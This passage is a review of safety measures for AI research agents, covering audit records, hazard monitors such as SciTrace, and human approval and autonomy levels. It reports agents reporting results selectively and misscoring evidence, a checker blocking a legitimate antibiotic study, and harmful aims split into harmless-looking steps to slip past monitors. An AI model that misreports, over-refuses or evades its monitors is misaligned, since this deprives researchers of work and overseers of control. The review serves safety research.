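*MLReplicate* (2026) tested both systems again, along with four others. Agent Laboratory did best of the six, while The AI Scientist v2 got no paper past automated screening. The benchmark measures the general quality of papers, so it neither confirms nor refutes the four failures. It concludes that automated review cannot reliably replace human judgement of scientific validity. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a paper on The AI Scientist, warns that the system's code can contain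 subtle errors that are hard to catch without manual inspection.

The layout of a record may also affect how accurately it can be audited. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research agent that saves checkpoints and the origin of each result for separate audit agents to inspect. In a test with 50 claims from this agent and 50 from each of two other systems, auditing was less accurate on the other systems' records. Those systems also had a different auditor, so the record may not explain the whole difference.

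### Brain Researcher's review before a claim

Brain imaging especially needs such records. When 70 teams analysed the same dataset, no two used the same workflow, and their conclusions differed substantially. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system that records how an agent reached a result and limits what the agent may claim.

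The researcher decides on the question, the acceptable analyses, the interpretation and the final wording. The agent may search for evidence, compare options, write code and propose claims. Software prevents it from inventing a tool, ignoring a block over missing data or counting a run as successful without its output files. A full study has five steps:

1. A "commitment card" fixes the question, the permitted alternatives and the criteria for success and failure. A hash reveals any later change.
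2. The researcher approves, changes or rejects the plan.
3. The software stores the plan, tool calls, logs and outputs in a "run bundle". A repaired run keeps the record of the original failure.
4. A review layer checks the bundle and marks each claim as accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred.
5. Only accepted and qualified claims enter the system's memory. If a summary conflicts with the run bundle, the bundle counts.

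A claim without a verdict therefore cannot proceed, however well the agent argues for it. The second step has an exception in a more autonomous mode, where an automated critic can approve the plan under a policy set in advance, so the record has to show whether a person or a program approved it.

One study compared brain connectivity in people with and without schizophrenia, using 480 versions of the analysis. A hypothesis about connections between different brain networks held in 12 of 24 relevant comparisons, always with two of the connectivity measures and never with the other two. The system marked the claim as qualified, which is much more informative than a paper based on whichever measure the team happened to choose.

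In the same study, a general-purpose coding agent took over the scoring after a server fault. It counted every statistically significant result as support for the hypothesis, even when the effect went in the opposite direction, so support looked almost universal. The automated review missed the mistake, and a person found it by inspecting the code and results. The team then added a check on the direction of effects and a warning for when another agent takes over.

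In a later test, the review layer accepted none of 16 invalid cases. With so few cases, the true error rate could be as high as 19%. The team also assembled the cases after fixing the schizophrenia error. That study had no commitment card, because the collaborators set out their hypotheses in their own protocol. It is good evidence that people can find errors in a detailed record, but not that the full five steps prevent them.

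### The responsibility gap

A record can name a responsible person, but blaming that person may be unfair. In their *Hastings Center Report* essay *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) argue that agents could create a responsibility gap, in which nobody is fully responsible for an error. A machine cannot be held accountable because it is not a moral agent, and a researcher who lacked training, did not know the agent's limits or could not understand its results would not be fully responsible either.

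American misconduct rules can leave such a gap. For research with Public Health Service funding, which includes NIH grants, misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Leaving out results in a way that makes the research record inaccurate counts as falsification. But these acts are misconduct only if the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, not through honest error.

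Suppose an agent runs 20 analyses and reports only the best, and a researcher publishes the result. If the researcher read the log, they knew about the other 19. If they never opened it, an investigator would have to show recklessness, which the rules define as indifference to a known risk. Recklessness should become easier to show as evidence that agents report selectively becomes more widely known. If no log exists, an investigator may be unable to show what anyone knew.

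Records therefore narrow the gap, but they also give researchers a reason not to read them, because anyone who has read the log can no longer claim ignorance. Institutions can remove that incentive by requiring a named person to confirm, before publication, that they have checked the main claims against the log.

Authorship rules assign responsibility more directly. According to *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026), most publishers and journals prohibit naming AI systems as authors, mainly because the systems cannot be held accountable for their work. The widely used criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also require every author to accept accountability for the work. In principle, every published study therefore has a person who is accountable for it.

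Resnik and colleagues compare this with a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent had a duty to supervise. This is a good answer to much of the earlier essay, which has two of the same authors. A scientist who could not check an agent's result may not deserve blame for the error, but can still be responsible for deciding to use that agent and publish the result.

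A paper with no eligible human author is a harder case. A scientist might give an agent a project, receive a finished draft two weeks later, make a few changes and submit it. Under the medical editors' criteria, that scientist may not have contributed enough to be an author, and the agent cannot be one. Resnik and colleagues would require people to take a substantial part from the beginning. If they did not, Resnik and colleagues suggest a person could audit the data or reproduce an experiment, though they consider this less than ideal. Such checks seem a useful contribution to agent-run research, provided the person has time to do them properly.

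Hosseini and colleagues also suggest naming an "AI guarantor" within the research team to take responsibility for the AI's contribution. A guarantor would need access to the full log and the power to hold back a paper. Without both, a junior researcher named as guarantor could be blamed for other people's decisions.

Authorship rules also depend on scientists disclosing that they used an agent. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a community roadmap by Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), reports that journals' disclosure policies have done little to curb undisclosed AI-assisted writing. It calls for software to enforce records of origin when data are captured. Software could similarly draft the disclosure statement from the log, listing the models, approvals and number of attempts. Scientists would then correct the draft instead of relying on memory. This would not catch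 someone who used an agent outside the logged system.

### Harm that a record cannot undo

Checking logs afterwards cannot undo the escape of a pathogen or the copying of a patient record. Logs can still help prevent such harm, because people take more care when others can trace their actions. But this deterrent did not stop the exports from UK Biobank, and it does not prevent honest mistakes by an agent.

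A log can limit harm if someone reads it before the damage becomes permanent. Gene-length DNA takes days to arrive, so a daily check could catch a bad order in time to cancel it. An agent can send a file out of a secure environment in seconds, so a daily check would reveal the transfer only after the data had gone. Software can monitor the log continuously and stop the agent, but this requires a rule written in advance, with all the difficulties of writing one.

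Records are a reasonable main safeguard for work that people can repeat or correct, such as an analysis of public data or a measurement of spare samples. Records also document the near misses that committees need for incident reports. Releases of organisms, exports of personal data and orders for hazardous materials need a check beforehand, and the record should show that the check took place.

Whether the effects of publication can be undone depends on what is published. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a well-known automated materials study whose published correction withdrew its main claims of novelty and removed a compound that had leaked from the training data. Science can recover from an error like that, even if other researchers lose time on it. But if a paper contains a working method for making something dangerous, retracting it will not delete the copies people have already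 downloaded.

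## Can a hazard be seen in a single step?

A check that stops harm beforehand can use only the information available when it runs. The simplest design evaluates each request on its own. The six-part permission rule is close to this because it uses only the request, a running count and the state of the instrument. Such rules are fast, and a laboratory can test them one request at a time.

Critics say the danger often lies in the sequence of steps. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) argues that a harmful aim can be broken into requests that each look plausible, with the evidence spread over earlier requests, tool results and the changes they cause. The blood-pressure example shows that such hazards exist, since two averages that were harmless separately revealed one person's reading when combined. People disagree about how common these hazards are in research, and whether software can catch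 them without stopping a lot of harmless work.

### What one request can reveal

*DreamGuard* (2026), a system for monitoring agents, distinguishes immediate hazards, where the current action is dangerous, from long-horizon ones, where the action looks harmless but contributes to a dangerous outcome. It also defines a first hazard step, the earliest action that would cause concrete harm if carried out. Even a long harmful sequence has such a step, so recognising the hazard in a single step depends largely on whether the request at that point contains enough information.

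A hazard can often be seen in a single step. A request to make a banned compound, for example, has to identify the compound, regardless of the earlier steps. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) assesses the compound and the requested activity separately, which makes it possible to allow a question about identifying a controlled drug and refuse one about making it. However, lists of compounds are a weak basis for these assessments because new drugs and close relatives of controlled ones keep appearing.

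In other cases the request looks the same whether or not it is safe. One plan in *ChemTriage* sends the robot the same command, for 120.5 millilitres of a reagent, whatever concentration the bottle's certificate gives. If the concentration is 0.48 moles per litre, that volume supplies the right amount and the run can go ahead. If it is 0.20, the volume supplies only 41.7% of the target, so the reviewer should reject the plan. If the certificate leaves out the concentration, the reviewer should ask.

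Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, prove what this costs. Suppose a share *p* of cases is harmful, and the harmful and harmless cases look the same to the gate throughout. The gate must then let the final action run equally often in both, with some probability *q*. Harm occurs in a share *pq* of all cases. To keep that share at or below a limit *α*, the gate needs:

*q* ≤ *α* / *p*

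The gate must therefore stop at least 1 − *α*/*p* of the harmless cases. If a quarter of the cases are harmful and the laboratory accepts harm in 5% of all cases, the gate must stop 80% of the harmless ones. A more capable model does not help, because the information it would need is missing.

This is the best argument against judging each request on its own, but it doesn't show that a gate needs the whole history, because one more record would be enough in the reagent case.

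### How SciTrace carries risk through a study

*SciTrace*, published in June 2026, builds on SafeScientist, the research agent whose safety checks don't share results. It adds a record of risk that is kept from planning through experiments and writing to the final review, and a check of each tool call against all earlier calls.

At each stage, a language model reads the current work, the warnings so far and similar past checks. It assigns one of five levels: safe, low-risk, warning, high-risk or block. It also picks the kinds of risk involved from a list of nine. The overall level is the highest signal so far, raised by one step if certain kinds of risk occur together, such as dual-use biology and hazardous synthesis.

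In the invented sequence below, A and B are two categories that trigger the extra step.

| Step | Category | Level of this step | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | None | Safe | Warning |
| 3 | B | Low-risk | High-risk |
| 4 | None | Safe | High-risk |

Step 3 would attract little attention by itself, but it raises the overall level because of the warning at step 1. Because the rule takes the highest signal, harmless steps never lower the level, and one mistaken warning during planning keeps it raised until the study ends. The rule only carries forward risks that some step has already raised, so if every step looks safe, the overall level stays at safe.

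Catching that kind of sequence is the job of the tool-call check. Before each call, a language model answers three questions. Is the research request harmful? Does this call, together with the earlier ones, form a dangerous sequence? Is the call safe by itself? The answers give a score:

*s* = 0.4 (if the request is harmful) + 0.4 (if the sequence is dangerous) + *r*

Here *r* is 0 for a safe call, 0.1 for an uncertain one and 0.2 for an unsafe one. The software allows the call if *s* is below 0.4, changes it if *s* is between 0.4 and 0.5, and blocks it if *s* is above 0.5. When it changes or blocks a call, the model suggests a safer alternative.

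SciTrace gives a dangerous sequence of individually safe calls a score of 0.4, which is enough to trigger a change. But a single unsafe call in a harmless project with no dangerous sequence scores only 0.2 and goes ahead. SciTrace uses SafeScientist's original tool monitor only as a fallback for errors, so a laboratory that adopted this scoring would still need ordinary permissions to stop a single bad command.

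### What the SciTrace tests found

The team ran SciTrace on SciSafetyBench's research and tool tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. SciTrace's share of safe tool calls was 13.5 to 14.9 percentage points higher than SafeScientist's, depending on the model, and 14.3 points higher on average.

To measure combined-step hazards, the team collected sequences in which SafeScientist had approved every call but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the whole sequence unsafe. They found 80 on Qwen2.5-72B, averaging 3.5 calls each. SciTrace flagged at least one call in 63 of them (78.8%). With so few sequences, the true rate could plausibly be between about 69% and 86%. Detection was worst in information science, where SciTrace flagged 9 of 14 sequences.

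The team also tested the two components separately on the same model:

| Version | Safe tool calls | Tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| SafeScientist | 78.1% | 87.0% |
| With the risk record | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| With the tool-call check | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| With both | 92.5% | 93.0% |

The tool-call check accounts for most of the gain in safe calls, while the risk record mainly leads to more refusals. In a further test, the team kept both components but gave the question about dangerous sequences no weight in the score. Safe calls fell from 92.5% to 86.0%, which is 7.9 points above SafeScientist, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on that question. The comparison isn't clean, because the other two questions got more weight and the model could still read the full history. But it suggests that much of SciTrace's advantage comes from judging requests better, and only part from judging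 sequences.

The evidence that the risk record's memory helps is also weaker than it looks. When a hostile agent joined the discussion and tried to persuade the others gradually, SciTrace resisted 64.8% of attempts, compared with 38.7% for SafeScientist, a gain of 26.1 points. The paper attributes this gain to the accumulated warnings. But the gain was almost as large, 25.8 points, when the attacker told the agents to play a different role, where remembering earlier turns should matter much less.

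### Four sequences in detail

The paper's four worked examples are more revealing than the averages, because a reader can check where each hazard appears.

In the chemistry example, an agent searched the literature, planned a synthesis and simulated one of its steps. SciTrace blocked the third call. According to the paper, the hazard could not be seen in any single call. But the second call contained the structure of a compound controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a check against a list of controlled chemicals could have stopped the work one call earlier.

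The medical example ended with a trial protocol that raised the dose of a drug quickly, with no break between doses and only monthly monitoring. SciTrace was right to change the protocol. However, all of those settings were in the final call, so a reviewer who saw only that call could have objected.

The biology example is an ordinary study of antibiotic resistance. The agent looked up a hospital pathogen's genome, searched a public database for resistance genes and asked for the predicted structure of one protein. SciTrace treated this as a dangerous sequence of steps and proposed a harmless laboratory strain instead. Researchers who need to know how the pathogen resists treatment would get an answer about the wrong organism. This looks much more like a false alarm than the success the paper claims. The paper is also inconsistent about the outcome, since the main text reports a block while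 a score of 0.4 should lead only to a change.

The example from information science comes closest to a true combined-step hazard. An agent built a sensitive profile of each employee by querying a staff directory, then a publications database, then salary bands. SciTrace gave the sequence a score of zero and allowed it.

Four examples cannot show what the other 76 sequences contained, but they do show that every call in a sequence can pass SafeScientist's monitor even when a single call reveals the hazard. The 78.8% figure measures only whether each call passed the monitor.

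### What the results leave open

All four models date from 2024. A current model might recognise more hazards from one request, or follow a long history more reliably, so the failures of SafeScientist and SciTrace are not a good guide to today's systems. The figures are also hard to compare across papers. In SciTrace's tests, 81.2% of SafeScientist's tool calls with GPT-4o were safe, while SafeScientist's developers reported no more than 50.0% with their monitor on. The two teams may have measured different things, so the 14.3-point gain holds only within SciTrace's tests.

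The AI judge matters more here than in most benchmarks because GPT-4o determined which sequences counted as dangerous. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its scores correlated with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only 0.62 in materials science and physics.

The most serious gap is that the team used only high-risk tasks. A checker that flagged every call would have scored 100% on the 80 sequences. The team argues that SciTrace does not simply refuse more, reporting that direct refusals rose by 5.9 points, while safe redirections rose by 12.2 and safely completed tasks by 19.2. The last two increases are too large to fit within the 5% to 8% of research tasks that SciTrace did not refuse, so they must rest on other tasks or another definition of refusal. Either way, they come from tasks chosen for being risky. False alarms matter more for agents than for chatbots because,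 as *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) points out, a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail.

### Harmful sequences and their harmless doubles

Yu and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that SciTrace lacks, though on data leaks instead of laboratory work. In their basic case, an agent reads a private record, summarises it and later sends the summary outside the organisation. They built 80 such leaks and 240 harmless counterparts. In some counterparts, the agent sent only public information. In others, it read the private record but then sent either nothing or an unrelated public document.

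They tested three gates with the same scoring rule. One received only the current request, one received the full history, and one received the earlier steps linked to the current request by shared files, identifiers or text. All three stopped every leak, but the request-only gate also stopped two-thirds of the harmless cases, the full-history gate stopped a third, and the gate that used linked steps stopped none.

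The full history did worse than the links because the scoring rule counted any earlier private record against the current request, even when the two were unrelated. SciTrace's overall level has a similar weakness because it never falls.

A second set of 2,000 sequences mixed private and public work in the same run. The gate that checked only the current request and the gate with links both stopped every leak without stopping any harmless run. The gate with the full history stopped every run, harmful or not. In this set, the leaking request contained the private marker itself, which probably explains why checking one request was enough.

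These results partly support both sides. Judging a single request is enough if it contains the evidence of a hazard, but otherwise leads to serious errors. Adding history helps only if the software can identify which parts are relevant.

However, the sequences were artificial, and the team wrote the scoring rule by hand. In more realistic tasks, using 984 recorded runs from each of two small models, choosing linked steps worked no better than choosing the same number of earlier steps at random.

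Yu and colleagues also show how a safety statistic can mislead. One of their gates limited the share of harmful steps, and with one model that share was only 2.7%. Yet harm occurred in 13.3% of the runs, the same as with no gate. The Toronto agent made 465 tool calls, so if one had been disastrous, 99.8% of its calls would still have been safe. Laboratories should count harmful studies as well as harmful calls.

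### Screening a whole protocol before it runs

A laboratory can avoid some of this difficulty by reviewing the complete protocol before the first step, since no check during the run can cover the later steps as well as the earlier ones. *AEGIS* (2026), a system for pipetting robots, is designed to catch errors in an experiment's logic that pass every syntax check. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026), a hackathon prototype, converts protocols written for different cloud laboratories into a single workflow map and applies biosafety, chemical and shipping rules to it.

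*PEN-STACK* (2026) checks genome-editing designs for potential misuse before it releases any protocol. It gave the expected answer on all eight test designs, but the team had used those same designs to specify the rules, so the error rate on new designs is unknown. The software marks designs it cannot check as "unassessed" instead of treating them as cleared, much like labelling novel work "unclassified".

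*ChemTriage* provides the best evidence so far, although it covers accidents and feasibility, not misuse. Its 102 cases include three versions of each of 34 published syntheses, with one laboratory record changed so that the records support the plan, contradict it or leave a gap. A model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family lists the plan's requirements and links each to a record. If an explicit requirement fails, the review stops. Otherwise, a stronger model reviews the plan again.

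The system approved only one of 33 plans that contradicted the records. On cases that both the system and the strongest model working alone completed, the system wrongly approved 6 of 64 unsound or incomplete plans, compared with 4 for the single model. But the system approved only 12 of 32 sound plans, and the single model only 5.

In separate tests, the models judged single quantities correctly 93.8% to 98.4% of the time. When the same kind of quantity appeared in a full plan, they approved only 13.9% to 19.4% of the sound versions. They sometimes withheld approval because of another possible hazard, such as an unrecorded filling limit for a sealed vessel, and sometimes because the plan lacked a fact that nobody could know until the experiment was over. Reviewing a whole protocol therefore gives a model the context it needs, but also many more reasons to withhold approval.

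A case from a committee of specialist models shows why warnings must be passed from one stage to the next. The lead reviewer recommended rejection, but the program that combined the findings discarded warnings it could not match to a listed record, which left none, and approved the plan. When the team replayed the case, the program approved the plan regardless of the lead reviewer's recommendation. This supports SciTrace's point about lost warnings better than SciTrace's own results do. In a small follow-up, preserving the stop decisions cut wrongful approvals from three of six to one of six but raised unnecessary holds from one of four to three of four.

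A protocol review, like a hazard assessment before a campaign, covers only the steps planned so far. If an agent chooses each experiment based on the last result, the review should be repeated, and each repeat should include what the agent has already done.

### Work divided among agents, accounts and laboratories

SciTrace's tool-call check reads the calls from the current session. If a second agent continues the work the next day, the check starts with an empty history. An institution can fix this by attaching the record to the project instead of the session. Materials can also have a record, and the container tracking that Delley and colleagues propose should in principle work whichever agent filled the container.

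The problem is harder between organisations, because each holds only part of the record. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that someone can design an experiment in one country and have robots carry it out in another, and that screening at that boundary is largely voluntary. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threats and safeguards, recommends monitoring across orders for DNA purchases that are split into several. If each part looks the same as ordinary work, the formal limit applies to each supplier separately, however good its software is.

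Shared records would help, but laboratories have good reasons to keep unpublished plans and customers' designs private. They could exchange a project identifier and a hazard class instead of the full protocol. That would catch honest mistakes, such as two teams each assuming the other had arranged a review. It would be less effective against people who hide the connection.

The leak experiments suggest that a method based on those links works only as well as the laboratory records them. When Yu and colleagues removed both the recorded links and the matching text, their gate missed every leak. When they deleted a fifth of the links at random in the mixed sequences and recalibrated the gate, it stopped every run.

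### A test that would settle the disagreement

The missing experiment would test different checkers on the same harmful research sequences and a harmless version of each. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, offers a template for building these pairs. It keeps the tools, system state and available actions the same, and changes only the facts that determine whether an action is permitted.

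For laboratory work, biologists and chemists should label the sequences independently, without seeing any checker's answer. They should mark the first step at which the hazard becomes recognisable and note whether that step alone reveals it. This would separate hazards that appear only when steps are combined from those in a single request that a weak monitor missed. The harmful cases could use safe stand-ins for dangerous materials, so that publishing the test would not teach anyone a dangerous method.

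One current model should then judge every sequence by four methods, using the current request, the full history, the linked steps, and the complete protocol before the run. The researchers would set each method to stop the same share of harmless work, say 5%, and compare how many harmful sequences each caught. About 200 harmful sequences per method would be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 80%. Repeating the test with part of the history removed would show how much protection is lost when work is divided.

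If the single-request version did about as well, laboratories could rely on permissions and labels, which are simpler and easier to inspect. If it did much worse, they would need to carry records from step to step despite the extra work. The test would not show how often steps combine to create a hazard in practice. To measure that, experts would have to review a random sample of real agents' logs, and no such review appears to exist.

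## Can human approval keep up with research agents?

When software cannot determine whether a sequence of steps is dangerous, it usually refers the question to a person. The Toronto researcher approved a whole campaign, a person at Chalmers read each yeast plan, and review committees approve projects before they begin. Each arrangement needs someone with the time to read the request and the knowledge to judge it. Reviewers can lack the time when an agent produces requests faster than anyone can read them, or the knowledge when judging those requests takes more expertise than they have.

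### The case for putting safeguards first

In *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, an early version of *Risks of AI Scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue that safeguards should come before more powerful agents. They point out that an agent built to finish a task may ignore the long-term risks of its plan or keep repeating a step that fails. It may also misuse a tool it does not understand, which in a laboratory could cause an explosion.

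Their remedy has three parts. First, users would need formal training and a licence, and someone would continually audit the logs of users' activity. Second, developers would make the agents better at recognising risk. Third, there would be oversight of the tools agents use and of how agents interpret the results of their actions.

The paper describes agents from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones are far more capable. This weakens the paper's argument based on agents' simple errors but strengthens its warning that agents become harder to monitor as they approach or exceed human ability. Tang and colleagues wrote that agents already outperformed most non-experts at chemical design. A reviewer who knows less chemistry than the agent has little basis for refusing its plan, so the proposal to train and license users matters more now.

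### The case against approving every step

A scientist quoted by GEN compares automated laboratories with self-driving cars and wants to "elevate humans to setting destinations" while machines do the driving. On this view, a person who has to approve every step is still running the experiment, and the approvals slow it down.

Human approval may not keep up with the volume of work that research agents produce. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, an AI-driven system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. It cut the cost of making a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark. At one minute per mixture, a person would have needed 600 hours to approve them all, or about ten hours a day without a day off.

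Human involvement can also make the result worse. For example, users can introduce errors the agent would have avoided when the information is too complex for them to follow, according to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay still describes full autonomy as too risky in most cases.

### Three ways to divide the decisions

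The strictest design requires a person to approve every action. It suits rare steps that nobody can undo, such as switching off the field that holds the ions in the Duke experiment. For routine work, it stops the agent whenever the reviewer is away. The Toronto agent would have halted at its first request during the eight and a half hours when the researcher sent no messages. A reviewer who sees only one tool call at a time also has as little context as a program that checks each call separately.

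In the second design, a person approves a plan and its limits, and software enforces them. *Safe-SDL* describes a system called Osprey that requires this approval before the agent touches any hardware. Each plan sets out which steps depend on others, what resources they need, and how safe the system rates them, with a measure of its confidence, so the reviewer has useful information to assess. But an agent that learns something unexpected must either stop or work within limits that no longer make sense.

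The third design gives the agent more freedom as evidence of its reliability grows. A laboratory might require human approval for every run in the first month, every plan in the second, and only unusual plans after that. People therefore review the agent most closely when they know least about it. But the laboratory needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to give the agent more freedom, and another for when to take that freedom away.

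### Two autonomy ladders

Both *Safe-SDL* and the Knight Institute essay arrange these choices in levels. The levels in *Safe-SDL* are for laboratories, while the essay covers agents in general and defines each level by the user's role.

| Level | Laboratory ladder | General ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person controls everything and the AI advises | None |
| 1 | A person approves each step | Operator: the person plans, and the agent helps on request |
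| 2 | The AI acts while a person watches continuously | Collaborator: both plan and work, and the person can take over |
| 3 | The AI acts alone within strict limits, with a person on standby | Consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice |
| 4 | The AI works for long periods with periodic checks | Approver: the agent asks only when it cannot proceed or before consequential actions |
| 5 | Full independence, which current systems cannot achieve | Observer: the person can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

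The level numbers on the two ladders do not match. Step-by-step approval is near the bottom of the laboratory ladder, while the "approver" role is near the top of the general one because an approver receives only occasional requests. The Toronto campaign would be at about level 3 on the laboratory ladder and level 4 on the general one. A supplier that advertises a "level 4" agent should therefore say which ladder it means.

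On the general ladder, the developer chooses how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its ability, so better models need not have more freedom. A very capable agent can still work at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action.

### What should trigger closer supervision

Under *Safe-SDL*, an agent moves up a level only after a long enough record without incidents, typically hundreds of successful operations. A safety incident or a broken limit automatically moves it down. It can move up again only after someone has found the cause and confirmed that the fix works.

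Hundreds of operations are enough evidence for some risks but not for others. If an agent completes *n* independent operations without an incident, the true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as:

3 / *n*

After 300 clean operations, the rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. Over 36,000 tests, that would mean 360 incidents, which is tolerable if each wastes a drop of reagent but not if each releases a toxic gas. The laboratory would need about 30,000 clean operations to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Those operations must also resemble the work that comes next, because a clean record with dyes is little evidence that work with explosives will be safe.

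The rule for moving an agent down also needs to define a broken limit carefully. If every refused request counted, the Toronto agent would have been moved down within the first hour, mostly because of duplicate requests about the same well. A more sensible rule would count actions that got past a check and repeated attempts to get around one.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The developer submits a working agent and evidence of how it behaves with users, and the outside body runs its own tests. Each certificate covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting. If any of these changes, the developer has to renew the certificate, though a minor update could go through a faster check.

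Laboratories need both triggers. An incident rule applies only after something has gone wrong, while a certificate can stay valid through a series of near misses if nobody changes the software. In Toronto, where users can choose the model from a menu, a single click could replace the agent that has the good record, which would end the certificate under the essay's rule.

### AutoDNA's eight-day run

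The best recent test of these ideas in a physical laboratory is AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turns a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment. It was published in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. 江 (2026) reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* that AutoDNA's agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the protocol, write the code, run the hardware and use the results to improve the next attempt.

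网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) describes a central planning agent that assigns this work to specialised agents and coordinates more than 20 types of instrument. In one demonstration, the system stored digital information in 78 strands of DNA and recovered it exactly. The run took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, during which people mainly cleared away waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them.

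That is one operation every 64 seconds for eight and a half days, so nobody could have approved them individually. Approving each protocol would have been much easier, since one protocol can contain hundreds of small movements. But when an instrument is busy, the system can switch to another one with the same function and rewrite the control code, so a reviewer who wants a particular instrument for safety reasons would have to say so in the approval.

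Limits are harder to set for this kind of agent, as another demonstration shows. AutoDNA tried different buffers, detergents, reaction times and concentrations to improve an enzyme-based method of making DNA. It reached an average yield of 97.8% per step, about the same as the best published result from human experts. Nobody had defined the full range of options beforehand, whereas the Toronto agent chose from 28 wells. A person could still set outer limits, such as a list of permitted reagents and a maximum concentration for each, but tight limits might have excluded the conditions that worked best.

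Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that over the whole study, besides keeping the machines supplied, people built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals.

Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who objected in *Nature*'s news coverage that once the operation is running, the user is no longer in the loop and "can't keep track of it". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replies that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps that a person must explicitly authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

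Chen largely accepts the objection, and the reply also shows that Lucks's complaint is about more than approval. Someone could have authorised the storage run on the first day and still not known on the sixth whether it was going as planned. People were in the room to refill the reagents, but they could do that without understanding how the agent would use them.

James Zou of Stanford University, whose commentary Turner also quotes, wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before they run. AutoDNA's simulator once caught code that would have measured a sample before the container was in the instrument, but it does not assess whether anyone should do the experiment. A person could make that judgement once per request, regardless of how fast the robots move.

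### PegasusAI Studio's approval rules

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar compromise for computational research. PegasusAI Studio lets scientists use AI agents to write, run and repair large computing jobs on shared machines. It has three settings. Under "assist", the agent only proposes changes. Under "approve", it makes changes itself but needs permission for riskier ones. Under "autopilot", it acts without asking.

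The default is "approve", which works as follows:

- The agent may read logs, documentation and results without asking.
- It may edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking.
- It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder.
- It must ask before submitting any workflow to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

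The third rule protects the other three because the agent's own settings are stored elsewhere in the home folder. An agent that could edit those settings freely might change which actions need permission.

The team tested the system on software that reconstructs the image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. Two runs failed because three of the four software packages they needed had not built properly. The agent found the cause from the error records and, with the user's approval, rebuilt the packages, fixing three further problems on the way. The next run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two prompts.

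Approval did not noticeably delay the work here, because one decision covered a whole run. In another case, a single run contained 350 jobs. The number of approvals depends on how often the agent submits a workflow, and a person can keep up with workflows for much longer than with individual jobs.

The users may not have read what they approved. For each failed run, the software keeps what Thareja and colleagues call a failure episode, which records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether they reran the workflow and how that run ended. It then asks whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The team wants to use the answers to decide which actions could eventually go ahead without approval. It had collected none when it wrote the paper, so the episodes don't yet provide evidence of how much freedom the agent should have.

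Even a full set of answers would show only how often the agent's repairs work, not how often a user would notice a bad one before approving it. If an agent is right 98% of the time, the episodes would look almost the same whether its users were very careful or very careless. To tell careful users from careless ones, the software would also have to record refusals, how long each request stayed open, and whether the user looked at the proposed change.

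### How well reviewers catch bad requests

*Safe-SDL* warns that too much information makes operators less vigilant, and that they could end up approving requests without properly reviewing them as agents grow faster and more complex. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that an agent with its own aims could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. These concerns are reasonable, but neither paper measures how often people approve agents' requests or how many bad ones they miss.

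The cases from research are mostly anecdotes. A scientist using the Lightfall platform noticed that the agent had connected a name to the wrong motor, and a person found the scoring error in the schizophrenia study after the automated review had missed it. Both understood the work and had enough detail to spot the problem, and neither was working through a long run of approval requests. People also miss errors even when they have plenty of time. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the correction of the automated materials study from Berkeley's A-Lab followed questions from outside researchers.

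The effect of expertise is also uncertain. PegasusAI Studio's users have mainly been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying system, so its successful repairs are weak evidence of how a newcomer would cope. An expert can understand more of the requests, but may also have stopped reading them closely after seeing many harmless ones.

PegasusAI Studio's evidence comes from computing and may not apply to laboratory work. A faulty computing job usually wastes some machine time and produces an error message, and it can be fixed and rerun. Pipetting mistakes, however, may use up the only sample and leave no sign that anything went wrong. Approval rates from programmers who use coding agents would have the same limitation, because programmers can often test a change and undo it.

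A simple calculation shows which measurements matter. Suppose a reviewer who has to approve everything catches a share *d* of the bad requests. If software selects only some requests for review, it will include a share *f* of the bad ones, and a less burdened reviewer will catch a share *c* of those. Selective review then catches more bad requests when:

*f* × *c* > *d*

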